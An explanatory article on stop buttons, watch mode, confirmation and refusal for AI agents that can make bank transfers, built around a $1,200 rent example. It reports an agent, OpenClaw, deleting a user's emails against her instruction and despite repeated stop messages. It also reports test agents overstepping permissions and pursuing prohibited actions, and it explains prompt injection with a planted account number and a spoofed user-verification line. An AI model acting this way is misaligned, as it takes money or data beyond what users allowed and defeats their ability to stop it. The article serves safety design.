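# Interrupting AI agents and having them refuse risky tasks: the case of bank transfers

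## What do interruption and refusal mean when an AI agent handles money?

A consumer AI agent is a product for the general public in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) takes actions towards a goal that its user sets. For example, while a chatbot can explain an electricity bill, an agent can open the electricity company's website, click through the forms and pay the bill. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an early agent called Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT that July as ChatGPT agent.

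Two safety features, interruption and refusal, limit the damage such a product can do. Interruption means that the user can pause, redirect or end a run in progress. An agent is interruptible if the user can do this at any time and with a predictable effect. Refusal means that the agent declines a task or a single action, whether or not the user would approve it. Moving money out of a bank account is the standard example of a task to refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists banking transactions first among its examples of tasks the agent would decline.

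A tenant might ask an agent to pay $1,200 in rent to a new landlord. The request is legal and routine, the kind of chore people want to delegate. But because the landlord is new, the bank has no earlier payment to compare this one with. The agent also has to get the account number from a source such as a lease, an email or a web page, and if the number is wrong, the rent goes to a stranger.

### How an agent reaches a bank account

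Most agents work in a loop. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the one that drives Operator. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, reasons in text about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and issues a click, a scroll or some typing. A new screenshot shows the result, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out each action and can pause or end the run.

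Paying the rent might take a few dozen passes through the loop. The agent finds the payments menu, opens the form for a new payee, types the landlord's details and the amount, and presses the button that sends the money. In the loop, the click that opens a menu and the click that sends $1,200 are both positions on a screen. A developer has to add a way to tell them apart, either by training the model to recognise the click that sends money or by having other software watch for it.

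An agent can reach the account by two routes. On the login route, it logs in to the bank's own website with the user's password and operates it as the user. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), banks dislike this because their systems cannot distinguish the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate records. In October 2026, after Meta launched an assistant called Muse, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said they do not permit outside agents to log in this way, while Wells Fargo published terms that leave the risk with the customer.

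The second route is a permissioned data connection. The user signs in through an intermediary such as Plaid, which passes selected account data to the product. ChatGPT's finance feature works this way, with read-only access. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists moving money and paying bills among the things the product cannot do. The tenant could ask whether paying $1,200 on Friday leaves enough for groceries, but would have to make the payment themselves.

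A read-only connection accepts no payment instructions, so the agent cannot make a payment through it even if the model misunderstands the tenant or is tricked. Interruption and refusal matter when the agent uses the tenant's login instead, because it can then do everything the tenant can do, and any restraint has to come from the model, the harness or the bank.

### From login to settlement

The transfer begins with a login, often backed by a one-time code. The agent then adds the landlord as a payee, with a name, an account number and (in the United States) a routing number that identifies the landlord's bank. It picks the account to pay from, the amount, the date and sometimes the payment method. The bank then shows a review page. At this point the payment is still a draft, and if the tenant closes the browser, no money leaves the account.

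The agent then clicks the submit button, which gives the bank an instruction. The bank checks it against the balance and its fraud rules, then sends the payment into a payment system. In settlement, money passes between the two banks, and the landlord's bank credits the landlord. The commit point, the step after which stopping the agent no longer stops the payment, is usually the submit button. The next section covers what a stop can still achieve before and after that point.

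How much a mistake costs after that depends heavily on the kind of payment.

Card payments are the easiest of the common payment types to reverse. The merchant charges the card, and a cardholder who disputes the charge can ask the card issuer to recover the money through the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. Bank debits are also collected by the recipient's side, as when a landlord's bank takes money from a tenant's account under an authorisation the tenant gave earlier. The tenant's bank can return an unauthorised debit, in many cases even weeks later. Both remedies work best when the customer never agreed to the payment or never got the goods. A tenant who authorised the payment but made a mistake has a weaker claim.

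Instant payments and wires are push payments, meaning the payer's bank sends the money. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an instant payment arrives within seconds at any hour, and the receiver can spend it almost at once. Older methods can look just as quick to the sender, but the money takes days to reach the receiver. The speed of instant payments leaves little time to notice an error. In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*, Visions Federal Credit Union tells its customers that payments over FedNow and Real-Time Payments, two American instant-payment systems, are final and irrevocable, and that a customer who gives the wrong account number is not guaranteed to get the money back.

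Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's system for wires between US banks. The sending bank instructs a Reserve Bank to debit its account there and credit the receiving bank's account. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014), the payment to the receiving bank becomes final and irrevocable when the Reserve Bank credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first. Before then, the tenant's bank may still be holding the wire for review, and a quick phone call might stop it.

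Even after the transfer is final, the tenant can ask for the money back. An honest stranger who receives $1,200 by accident may return it as a new payment, but a fraudster won't.

### Why transfers make a good test case

A transfer is easier to define than most things an agent should be careful about, such as tactless emails, because money either left the account or it didn't. The harm from an error is also clear. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes Operator's tests and safeguards, grades mistakes from a typo in an email up to "transferring a large sum to the wrong party". Some kinds of transfer also can't be reversed. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of the financial software company Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside in *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

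The definition doesn't always separate transfers from purchases clearly. If the landlord takes cards through a website, the tenant's $1,200 rent payment looks like a purchase. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks before completing a purchase but should not help at all with transfers between financial accounts. The same rent can therefore fall under either rule, depending on how the landlord collects it.

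The case for caution with AI agents that handle money rests mainly on what an error would cost, and much less on the number of errors so far. In October 2026, IBTimes UK noted in *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* that the reports behind the banks' restrictions did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

### Five controls

An agent that can reach a bank's website has at least five controls that people often group together as "keeping a human in the loop." These controls depend on different parts of the system.

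| Control | Who or what triggers it | What happens to the rent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The user | The tenant presses stop, and the harness pauses or ends the run |
| Takeover | The user, sometimes at the agent's request | The tenant operates the browser directly, for instance to type the bank password, then hands it back |
| Watch mode | The harness, when the user stops watching | The run pauses on the bank's site until the tenant returns |
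| Confirmation | The agent, before certain actions | The agent presents the payment and goes on only if the tenant approves |
| Refusal | The agent | The agent declines to make the transfer, and the tenant's approval makes no difference |

Watch mode is OpenAI's name, and other products use various names for the other controls. OpenAI let Operator users take over the browser at any point and said that the product took no screenshots of what they typed while in control. It later applied watch mode to ChatGPT agent whenever the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, and kept watch mode on for the rest of the run. An agent that refuses transfers may still have reasons to use the bank's site, such as looking up a balance, so refusal and watch mode can operate together.

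Software enforces some of these controls and the model's training produces the others, which is arguably the more useful way to divide them in practice.

 

A stop button and watch mode run in the harness, so they work even when the model has badly misread the page. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation and to refuse, but these behaviours fail when the model does not recognise that its next click is consequential. Unlike a stop, however, a refusal does not need the user to be paying attention.

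### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator by which of three parties might be "misaligned", that is, might act against what the user or society would want.

The user might be misaligned and ask for something harmful. In the rent example, a thief could get into the tenant's ChatGPT account and tell the agent to send $1,200 to their own account. Confirmation and a stop button are useless here because the thief would be the one using them, but the agent could still prevent the theft by refusing to make the transfer.

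The model might be misaligned, which in the system card mostly means that it makes a harmful mistake. It might pick the previous landlord from the list of payees, or get a digit of the account number wrong. OpenAI found that Operator, which works from screenshots, almost always read long strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made errors in doing so. Bank account numbers are shorter, but a model could misread them in the same way. All five controls can help against a mistake if somebody or something notices it in time.

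Finally, the website might be misaligned. A page or an email that the agent reads while looking for the landlord's details could contain a planted notice that the account number has changed. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Confirmation helps only if the tenant compares the number on the screen with one from a source the attacker does not control.

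The scheme poorly fits one common case, in which the landlord is a fraud and the flat does not exist. The tenant wants to pay, the agent pays the right account, and no web page has attacked the agent, but the tenant still loses $1,200. Of the five controls, only refusal reliably prevents the loss, and it does so by blocking honest rent payments as well.

OpenAI's two system cards also classify the refusal of transfers differently. The Operator card presents it as a guard against the model's mistakes. The later card lists transfers under harmful or disallowed requests by the user, near gambling and the purchase of regulated goods. The first reason seems to fit the tenant better, since there is nothing wrong with the tenant's request. Unlike the second, it also weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

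### Measuring whether the controls work

Recall is the share of cases in which the agent refused or asked, out of those in which it should have. If an agent refuses 47 of 50 test requests for transfers that its rules forbid, its recall for refusals is 94 percent, the figure OpenAI reported for Operator on high-risk tasks such as banking transactions. The other three requests got past this control, though a confirmation or an attentive user might still have caught them.

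An agent that refuses every request scores 100 percent on recall, so testers also need the over-refusal rate, the share of permitted requests that the agent declines. If the tenant and others make 200 permitted requests, such as checking whether last month's rent went out, and the agent declines 10 of them, the over-refusal rate is 10/200, or 5 percent.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If testers plant a false account number in 50 emails and the agent uses it in 3 cases, the rate is 3/50, or 6 percent. An attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from the failures may do better.

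## What happens when a user stops an agent partway through a transfer?

Stopping an agent prevents further clicks, but it doesn't reverse anything the bank has already accepted. For the tenant paying $1,200 in rent, the outcome depends on how far the agent has got and which part of the system carries out the stop. An ordinary chat message works only if the model reads it and complies, while a stop button works through the harness.

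### Where a stop acts

The obvious way to interrupt an agent is to type a message into the chat. In the simplest design, the harness adds the message to the text that the model reads before choosing its next action. The message has no effect until the model's next turn, when the model has to interpret it correctly and act on it.

A user's message can reach the model too late to stop a transfer. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, if a user sends a message during a run, OpenClaw finishes the tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) in the model's current reply before passing the message on. Suppose a tenant is using the agent to pay rent, and the model has issued three actions together: enter $1,200, click "continue" and click "submit". If the tenant writes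 "hang on, that's the old account number" during the first action, OpenClaw still carries out the other two, and the model reads the message after the rent has been sent.

This default setting in OpenClaw is called "steer". In two other settings, "followup" and "collect", ordinary messages wait until the run has ended, so a correction to a payment would arrive after the payment. A fourth setting, "interrupt", aborts the run and starts on the newest message.

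A harness can also check messages for stop phrases itself. In OpenClaw, sending "/stop", or a word like "stop" or "abort" on its own, ends the run without passing through the model. The software compares the message with a fixed list, so the exact wording matters.

A stop button avoids the problem of wording because the harness stops carrying out actions and calling the model. The user can still press it too late to stop a click that the browser has already sent to the bank. The stop signal also has to reach the harness, which may be running on another computer or in a data centre.

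Takeover stops the agent by giving the user control of the browser. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the user could choose takeover from a menu, and the agent also prompted for it when a site needed a login. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser, so this describes the older product. Takeover has an advantage over a plain stop because the tenant sees the bank's page exactly as the agent left it and can delete a draft or log out. Handing the browser back is riskier. ChatGPT agent had no screenshots of what the user had done and tried to continue from where it had been. If a tenant finished the payment by hand and then returned the browser, the agent might see an empty payment form while its chat still contained an instruction to pay the rent.

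Watch mode paused the run automatically if the user was inactive or left the page (in Operator) or the conversation (in ChatGPT agent). It worked like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. OpenAI described the feature as a way to make the user supervise, but software can only check for signs that someone is there. The tenant might be comparing the account number with the lease, or watching television with the right window open. The harness also has to recognise the site as sensitive before watch mode can start.

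Finally, the tenant can cut off access at the bank. If the bank ends the agent's logged-in session, it rejects the agent's next request regardless of what the model or the harness does. Changing the password may not be enough, since some services leave existing sessions open, so it is safer to sign out every device where the bank allows it. Logins can also persist in the agent's own browser. ChatGPT agent kept cookies (small files that can keep a browser logged in) from one session to the next, and users who wanted to clear saved logins had to sign out of the sites and delete the cookies in their settings.

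Revoking a read-only data connection only stops the agent from reading the account, because no payment could have gone through it.

| Way to stop | What carries it out | Works if the model misreads or ignores the user? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | The model | No | The model may read it late or fail to comply |
| Recognised stop phrase | The harness | Yes | The message has to match a fixed list |
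| Stop button | The harness | Yes | The signal has to reach the harness in time |
| Takeover | The harness | Yes | The agent may misjudge what changed once it resumes |
| Watch mode | The harness | Yes | An inattentive user can still count as present |
| Ending the bank session | The bank | Yes | Payments the bank has accepted still go ahead |

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

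Her own posts show that she tried to stop the agent by message. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the posts on his blog and transcribed her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete mail, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

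Yue said it started because her real inbox, unlike the small test inbox on which the agent had behaved well, was large enough to trigger compaction. In compaction, the harness shortens a long conversation, usually by summarising its older parts, so that it still fits in what the model can read at once. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She called it a "rookie mistake", Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. But the mistake is easy to make, because a small test doesn't reveal that a longer job will drop the instruction. If a tenant types "always ask me before paying anyone" into a long-running chat, that instruction could be lost in the same way.

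Compaction explains the deletions but not why three stop messages had no effect. The most likely reason is that OpenClaw required an exact match to a short list of stop words, which its developers expanded within days. Until then, the words that ended a run when sent alone were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and none of Yue's messages matched them exactly. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the next test version also recognizes "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and accepts capital letters followed by exclamation marks. The code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, also adds "stop don't do anything". Together, these additions cover all three of her messages.

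This strongly suggests that the harness had handled the messages as ordinary text, although neither Yue nor the developers have confirmed it. If so, the single word "stop" would probably have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't. The messages may have waited in a queue while the commands ran, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot fits either possibility.

Adding more stop phrases only partly fixes the problem. The new version still requires the phrase to be the whole message, so "Stop, that's the wrong landlord" would presumably go to the model like any other message. People in a hurry tend to add reasons like this. A stop button avoids the problem, and OpenClaw's web interface has one, but Yue was using a messaging app on her phone.

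The agent probably did less damage than some accounts suggest. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry conference that it had deleted the entire inbox, but the command visible in the screenshot spared recent mail and a list of emails to keep. The command also moved messages to the trash, where many email services keep them for some time, whereas the tenant's bank has no such folder for payments. At least two minutes passed between Yue's first and last orders to stop, and an instant payment takes seconds.

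### Stopping the rent payment at three points

Suppose the tenant has a stop button that works immediately. What the stop leaves behind depends on when the tenant presses it. (Banks differ in the details, so the following describes a typical payment website.)

Suppose the tenant stops the agent before the bank saves the landlord as a new payee, when the agent has typed the landlord's name and half the account number into the form. On most sites, this text exists only in the browser until someone submits the form, and closing the page discards it. There is no payment to undo. The agent's browser may still be logged in to the bank, though, so the tenant should sign out. The chat or the agent's screenshots may also contain the account number. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's screenshots until the user deleted the chat, and then removed them from its systems within 90 days.

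If a tenant stops the agent after the bank saves the payee but before the agent submits the payment, no money moves, but the bank still has an account number saved under "landlord". If the agent misread a digit or took the number from a fraudulent email, the saved number is wrong. Next month the tenant may choose "landlord" from the list without looking at the number, and a bank may apply fewer checks to a saved payee than to a new one. To prevent this, the tenant would have to delete the payee or compare the number with the lease. A tenant who just closes the chat will probably do neither, because nothing seems to have happened.

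Stopping the agent after the commit point prevents further actions, which could include a second payment, but it doesn't cancel the payment already submitted. If the agent scheduled the rent for Friday, the tenant can usually cancel it on the bank's website before then. If it sent an instant payment, the money has probably arrived, and the tenant can only ask for it back.

A stop is hardest to handle around the moment the agent clicks submit. Suppose the browser has sent the instruction, but the tenant presses stop and the run ends before the bank's confirmation page loads. The chat may correctly say that the agent has stopped, and the tenant may assume that the rent hasn't gone. If the tenant then asks the agent to try again, the rent could be paid twice, and the landlord would receive $2,400. Software that sends payments directly to a bank can often prevent this by giving each instruction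 a unique number, so that resending it has no further effect. Filling in a web form again usually creates a new instruction with a new number. The tenant therefore has to check the bank's list of pending payments before retrying, and an agent that resumes after a stop should do the same.

Stopping can also leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose the tenant already has a monthly payment set up to the previous landlord, and the agent cancels it before setting up the new one. A stop between these steps leaves the tenant with no rent payment. In the opposite order, a stop halfway would leave both payments active. A careful agent would prepare the new payment as a draft, cancel the old one, and submit the new one last. Even then, the tenant needs a list of what the agent completed, because they can't tell from the word "stopped" which payments now exist.

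### Work that continues after the stop

Everything so far assumes a single agent with one task, but larger agents often split a job among subagents, which are further runs of a model that the main agent starts and directs. One might look for the landlord's account number while another opens the bank's website. A message to the main agent may not reach them. According to OpenClaw, its command for redirecting a run goes to the active run in the current session, and its subagents report back to the session that started them. If the message only changes the main agent's plan, a subagent that already has its instructions may carry on paying the rent. A dependable stop would have to end every run belonging to the task and cancel any actions waiting to start.

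A schedule can also continue after a user stops the agent. ChatGPT agent let users repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly. If a tenant had stopped October's rent payment, November's would still have started on time unless the tenant also paused or deleted the schedule on a separate page.

Turning off the computer does not always cancel the work either. According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a scheduled task missed while the computer is asleep runs once the computer wakes (quoted by Willison, February 2026). A tenant who closes the laptop to prevent a payment might therefore trigger it by opening the laptop the next morning. In OpenClaw, some interrupted tasks have resumed after a restart since version 2026.9.2 (*Release notes*, 2026). That is convenient after a power cut, but a task might also resume when the user had closed the program to stop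 it.

Some agents run all the time in a data centre. OpenAI announced one such product, dots, on 29 September 2026. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, often delegates to subagents, and follows up by text message, email or Slack. If a user gave a dot a bank login, closing every device the user owned would not stop it. The same would be true of Meta's Muse if it had a bank login and kept working in the cloud after its user went to bed.

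Watch mode, at least in the form OpenAI used before, can't protect such a user, because an always-on agent is meant to work when nobody is watching. A product could keep a narrower version, in which the dot continues other work overnight but stays off the bank's site until its user returns. The appendix doesn't describe how a user stops a dot, but it does describe software that can step in without the user. A second model reviews certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and a separate monitoring system alerts OpenAI's security team to the most serious problems.

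OpenAI also tested whether dots adapt when their permissions change during a task. In each of 49 test episodes, the testers changed something partway through, such as withdrawing a permission or altering what the agent was allowed to work on. The agent responded correctly in 45 episodes (92 percent), including all 17 in which a permission was explicitly changed. OpenAI attributed the four failures partly to ambiguity about the intended limits. The results are encouraging for a tenant who withdraws permission to pay while the agent is still looking for the account number, but 17 episodes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. An agent that failed in 16 percent of such cases would still pass 17 in a row about one time in twenty (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05).

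The agent had more trouble when permissions changed without anyone mentioning it. In another test, dots worked through a series of related tasks and had to infer from records and context what each one allowed. OpenAI found moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent with ten. It found no severe cases in either setting. The increase matters for an agent that runs for months, because a user who gives it permission in March to pay one month's rent may have forgotten by June and never think to withdraw it.

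### What experiments on interruption have found

Often the user wants to correct a task and let it continue. How well this works depends on the model, and researchers have begun to measure it.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, used school and competition mathematics problems and programming tasks to test models that write out their reasoning before answering. They first let the model finish each problem and recorded the length of its reasoning. They then ran the problem again, cut the reasoning off at a set point between 10 and 90 percent of that length, and inserted an interruption. The interruption was an instruction to answer at once, an instruction to hurry, or a change to the problem.

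The researchers made the models stop reasoning and answer by closing the section of text set aside for reasoning, then letting them keep writing. Accuracy was generally better the later the cut came. After early cuts on hard problems, however, the models often carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks they did this in comments, the notes in a program that a computer ignores. These results are a warning about designs that ask the model to stop itself, but they are little guide to how a proper stop button would perform, because a harness can simply stop running the model.

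Telling a model to hurry caused a different failure, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". On the harder tasks, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. Nobody ran this test on payments, but a tenant who writes "just send it, I'm late" may be asking the agent to skip checking the account number.

Changes to the problem lowered performance the most, by up to 60 percent when they came late. In one programming task, a band's score could be anything from 0 to *y*, and the interruption corrected the lowest score to 1. One model went back to the original problem, found the contradiction, and began to treat the correction as possibly wrong. The researchers added a line, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This fixed the issue completely on the easier mathematics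 problems but helped less on harder problems.

That fix would need care in an agent with access to a bank account. An attacker could put the same sentence on a web page, next to a new account number, and a model that accepted it there could easily be tricked into sending money to the attacker. The harness can distinguish the user's messages from text on a page, so the harness should mark which is which, in a form that text on a page can't imitate.

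The tests were also limited mainly to models whose internals are open to outside researchers, because most commercial services don't let anyone insert text into a model's reasoning. None of the tasks used a website where earlier actions had lasting effects.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on working websites. They took 165 tasks from an existing benchmark, covering an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a map. For each task, they wrote an incomplete or mistaken request and a later message that fixed it by adding a detail, correcting an error or withdrawing a requirement. The agent began on the flawed request and received the message after 60 percent of the number of steps it had taken in an uninterrupted run.

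Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks, or 55 percent, when the message added a detail. The three non-Claude models completed about 23 to 30 percent. Most successful agents finished within about ten actions after the message, and allowing more actions helped only a little.

The results don't show that interruption caused all of the failures. Opus completed only 22 of the tasks without the added detail, so the message helped a lot, and it turned a success into a failure just once. Zou and colleagues didn't report how the agents would have done with the complete request from the start. Some of the 74 tasks that Opus failed after the message may have been too hard for it anyway. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

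The most useful part for payments is an example of an agent failing. A user asked whether walking or driving to a university would be quicker, and by how much. After the agent had filled in a starting point and calculated a route, the user added that the trip would start at a museum called Randyland. In the unsuccessful run, the agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form, so it reported an answer for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point, had the site recalculate the route, and then answered.

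The same error would occur on a bank's website if a tenant wrote that the landlord had a new account number, and the agent replied that it had noted the change but then submitted the form with the old number. The reply would reassure the tenant just when they needed to stop the payment. The safest correction is to stop the agent, check the form, and start the payment again. Failing that, the agent should reread every field on the page after each correction instead of relying on its memory of the conversation.

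### Could an agent learn to avoid being stopped?

A stop button is of little use if the agent learns to act before anyone can press it. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how an agent trained with rewards could learn to avoid interruption without anyone intending it.

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, with a larger reward for the outside work. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. As an illustration, suppose that sorting earns 6 points, a completed trip outside earns 10, an interrupted trip earns nothing, and it rains half the time. A trip outside then earns only 5 points on average. The interruptions therefore teach the robot to stay inside even on dry days, though the person meant only to keep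 it out of the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions don't distort its learning in this way. Over time, it should come to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the action the agent chose with another, such as shutting down.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning is a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and moves its estimate towards

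r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. What matters is the maximum. Once the robot is outside, carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. The maximum is 10 whether or not somebody then shuts the robot down, so (with γ set to 1) going outside keeps its value of 10, and the robot keeps going out.

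A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that came next. On rainy days that action is shutting down, which is worth 0, so the estimate for going outside settles at about 5 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible but becomes so with a small modification.

The result for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and that interruptions are never completely certain, although their probability may approach one. If interruptions were certain, the robot would never complete a trip in the rain and couldn't learn what one is worth. The result concerns only what the agent learns, so it doesn't guarantee that a stop arrives in time or that stopping halfway leaves things in good order.

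Probably little of this carries over to language models, though that is uncertain. In most consumer products, pressing stop during a rent payment doesn't change the model at that moment, because its training is already over. The risk arises if a developer later trains a model on records of such runs. Developers commonly train agents with methods that make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. If every interrupted run counts as a failure, the training could discourage whatever tended to come before an interruption. That might include showing the user the account number and waiting, which gives the tenant a chance to object. In this respect, these methods resemble Sarsa more than Q-learning.

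Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data wouldn't entirely solve the problem. A larger share of the remaining runs would be ones in which the agent clicked submit before anyone could react, and the model would learn from them. A developer could instead score a prompt, orderly halt as a success, though the scoring would have to avoid rewarding the agent for provoking interruptions.

Unlike the warehouse robot, language models also follow written instructions. An agent told to "pay the rent by Friday, whatever happens" could treat an obstacle as something to get around, even if it never learned to avoid interruption. OpenAI reported that in about 15 to 17 percent of runs in the tests for dots, GPT-6 Astra kept pursuing an action after a warning had prohibited it. Giving it more or less time made little difference. A warning is weaker than a stop because it leaves the model running,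 but the figure is still a good reason to have the harness enforce the stop. An agent confined to a browser has no obvious way to interfere with its harness, but one that can run commands on the same computer as its harness might be able to. In that case, the surest way for the tenant to protect the account is to end the agent's session at the bank.

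## When should an agent act, ask or refuse?

A stop button helps only if the tenant notices a problem before the agent clicks submit. Often nobody is watching that closely, so the agent needs a rule for deciding, before it submits, whether to make the payment, ask the tenant first, or refuse.

### Grading tasks and actions

When OpenAI wrote the rules for Operator, it distinguished tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps the agent takes to reach them. Buying a pair of shoes is a task, while searching for shoes, opening the checkout and completing the purchase are actions. OpenAI graded both by how much they could harm the user or other people, and by how easily someone could reverse a bad result.

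OpenAI chose Operator's safeguards according to how it graded the risk of each task. Buying the wrong pair of shoes is a nuisance, so Operator could shop for shoes but had to ask the user before completing the purchase. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI barred some tasks, such as buying and selling shares, because it judged the risk too great.

How much the agent can do for the tenant depends on whether a rule applies to the whole task or to a single action. If the rule bars the task of paying by bank transfer, the agent declines as soon as it reads the request. If the rule bars only the final click, the agent can open the bank's website and fill in the form for the tenant to submit. This saves the tenant most of the work, but the tenant still has to check the form, and the agent may already have saved a wrong payee.

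How often an agent makes errors is a separate question from how severe or reversible they are. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email chores. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were worse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. None of the five was a bank transfer, and newer models probably make fewer errors, so these results are only a rough guide to how often a rent payment would go wrong.

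### Five payments that are hard to place

The two grades work well for shoes. They give less clear answers for several common ways of moving money.

| Payment | What an error could cost | How easily the user can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the user's own accounts | Usually little, because the user still has the money | Usually by sending it back |
| A bill | A late fee, or a credit to another customer's account | Often, with the company's help |
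| To a friend | The whole amount, if it reaches a stranger | Only if the stranger agrees, in most cases |
| Cryptocurrency | The whole amount | Almost never without the recipient's help |
| Shares | Whatever the price moves in the meantime | By selling them, but not at the old price |

On a plain reading, ChatGPT agent's ban on transfers between financial accounts covers even those that hardly seem to need the user's confirmation, such as moving $1,200 from savings to a current account. Caution can be warranted because taking money out of a retirement account can trigger a tax bill, and emptying the account that pays the rent can make the rent payment bounce. The agent may also be wrong about who owns an account. Some banks let customers nickname outside accounts, so an account labelled "Savings" could belong to someone else.

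A bill payment differs from other transfers mainly in who receives it. An electricity company has a customer number for each household and staff who can trace a missing payment. But a bank's website may use the same form for bills and other transfers, and some other payments, such as rent, are arguably bills too. A rule that lets an agent pay bills but not make other transfers therefore needs a test that software can apply, such as whether the payee is in the bank's directory of companies.

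The two grades conflict for a payment to a friend. A $24 share of a dinner is a small loss, but the money is hard to get back if the agent pays the wrong one of two people with the same name.

For cryptocurrency, both grades support refusal. No bank can recall the money. Operator also misread wallet addresses. Bitcoin addresses contain a built-in check that catches most misread characters, which reduces the danger, but a valid address belonging to a thief would still pass.

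OpenAI barred Operator from buying shares, even though a user can sell them again within seconds while the market is open, which makes them look safer than rent by reversibility alone. Its guidelines for Operator's users suggest a reason for the ban, since they warn against automating decisions in "high consequence domains like stock trading" without complying with the law. Choosing which shares to buy is a decision about someone's savings, and it can go badly even if the agent carries it out correctly. An order for ten shares that the user has already chosen carries much less of this risk, but the ban covers it too.

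### What each choice is worth

A simple model shows how the likelihood of an error changes the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the transfer is wrong. A correct transfer is worth *B* to the tenant, mostly in time saved, and a wrong one costs *L*. Asking costs *c* in time and attention. If the transfer is wrong and the agent asks, the tenant catches the error with probability *r*. The average value of each choice is then:

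- Act: (1 − p)B − pL
- Ask: (1 − p)B − p(1 − r)L − c
- Refuse: 0

Suppose a correct payment saves the tenant $5 worth of effort, a wrong one loses the whole $1,200, and answering the agent's question takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If one transfer in a hundred is wrong, acting without asking has an expected value of $4.95 − $12, or −$7.05. If the tenant catches 80 percent of errors when asked, asking has an expected value of $4.95 − $2.40 − $0.50, or $2.05, so the agent should ask.

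Now suppose the account number arrived in an unexpected email. The chance of an error might be 20 percent, and if the email is convincing, the tenant might have only a 50 percent chance of catching the error. Acting is then worth −$236 and asking −$116.50, so the agent should refuse.

The formula for asking minus the formula for acting is prL − c, so asking beats acting when the loss the tenant can expect to prevent, prL, exceeds the cost of the question, c. Asking beats refusing when p is below (B − c) / (B + (1 − r)L). With the same dollar figures, the best choice depends on p and r as follows.

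| Share of errors the tenant catches (r) | Act if p is below | Ask if p is between | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.05% and 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.08% and 0.74% | 0.74% |
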